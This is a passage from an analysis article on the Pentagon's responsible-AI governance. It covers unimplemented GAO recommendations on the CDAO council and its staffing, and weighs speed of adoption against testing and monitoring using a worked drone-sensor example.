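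The current leadership may no longer want some of the unfinished lines. The count is also a poor measure of safety, because a finished line can be a document that nobody uses. GAO found that the CDAO had tracked whether tasks were completed but had no measures of responsible AI itself, according to Bureaucracy Times. The CDAO now has orders to measure speed every month.

### What happens to GAO's advice

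GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council, setting out members' roles and a meeting schedule, and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. A GAO representative told Eisner that the Pentagon had carried out neither by 22 October. The Pentagon didn't answer Eisner's question about timing.

It doesn't appear to have announced either step by early December. The office may even have lost people. An anonymous source told Vincent in late November that several senior roles there were empty and that Col. Molly Solsbury no longer ran the Maven Smart System program.

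The Pentagon's agreement is a weak sign that it will act soon. It also agreed with all seven recommendations in GAO's 2022 review of military AI. In late 2023 all seven were still open, Czyz said in DefenseScoop's *Government watchdog prepares to assess Pentagon’s revamped AI strategy* (2023). The Pentagon has since carried out six of them.

| GAO review | Subject | Recommendations to the Pentagon | Latest known status |
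|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | AI strategy, inventory and collaboration | 7 | 6 implemented, 1 open |
| December 2023 | AI workforce | 3 | 2 open, 1 partly addressed |
| April 2026 | Lessons from buying AI | 1 | Pentagon agreed |
| October 2026 | Council charter and staffing | 2 | Both open |

Most of the six recommendations the Pentagon has carried out resulted in documents, such as a better strategy and a glossary of AI terms. The one recommendation from 2022 that remains open is to define who does what when components work together on AI. According to the GAO page that tracks it, officials issued a charter for the CDAO in November 2024, a month later than expected. A second document, on the components' roles, had not appeared by August 2025, when the department moved the office and ordered a rewrite. Officials now expect to finish in April 2027, five years after GAO made the recommendation.

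GAO's recommendations about the AI workforce have made less progress. In 2023 GAO found that the Pentagon couldn't fully identify its AI workforce, so it couldn't forecast how many AI workers it would need. Officials planned to label the relevant jobs in their personnel data by September 2026 and said they needed more money to finish. As of September 2025, they hadn't updated GAO for a year.

Based on this record, the council will probably get its charter before the division gets its seven people. A working group's charter needs a few pages and a signature, but it may have to wait for the larger rewrite of the CDAO's own charter.

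GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out the earlier recommendations on collaboration and the workforce. The Barrier Removal Board couldn't waive such a law, although it can waive the 2021 memo.

### Is delay the greater risk?

Hegseth wouldn't agree that the missing charter is worth much time. In a speech at SpaceX on 12 January 2026, he complained of "committee cycles measured in months and years" and said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He didn't define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean getting an AI system to do what people intend. In a speech about committees, it could also mean agreement among offices. His claim is much easier to defend if he meant that some offices will be unhappy than if he meant that weapons software may not do what its operators want.

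He has a good argument in either case. Soldiers who go without drone sensors for a year while officials write guidance may die as a result, and those deaths won't appear in any report on AI failures. Early use also produces data that improves the software, as it did with the Navy's mine hunters. In the strategy, he says he wants feedback from operators "within days not years".

GAO repeats the reasoning of the Pentagon's 2022 plan that testing and oversight speed up adoption, because people hesitate to use systems they don't trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University made a similar point to Oliverio, that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI".

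Some evidence supports this. Cadets and civilians in the West Point experiment often rejected an AI's correct advice, although the study probably overstated how often. But nobody has shown that the Pentagon's guidelines have sped up anything, and Maven doesn't fit the theory well. Thousands of people were using it in 2025, when the council didn't meet for months, and too much trust in AI is one reported cause of the Minab school strike. The better argument for testing and monitoring is that they help people trust a system the right amount, which will sometimes mean using it less.

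An invented example shows when speed is worth the risk. A brigade is losing vehicles to drones. A new sensor would save one vehicle a month if it works in the local terrain. If it doesn't, crews who rely on it will watch less carefully and lose one extra vehicle a month. The brigade can use the sensor for all six months, or test it for one month and use it for the other five only if it works.

If the sensor has a 50 percent chance of working, using it at once saves no vehicles on average, because the gains and losses cancel out. Testing it first saves 2.5. At 90 percent, using it at once saves 4.8 vehicles and testing first saves 4.5, so Hegseth would be right. The two choices save the same number at about 86 percent. But the brigade can hardly know that the chance is 90 percent unless someone has already tested the sensor somewhere similar.

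If the brigade monitors the sensor's mistakes and switches it off after one bad month, it loses one vehicle instead of six when the sensor fails. Using the sensor immediately then becomes the better choice if it has more than a 50 percent chance of working. A commander in a hurry therefore has more reason than anyone to want monitoring. Three of the ten officials couldn't say whether their systems would have it.
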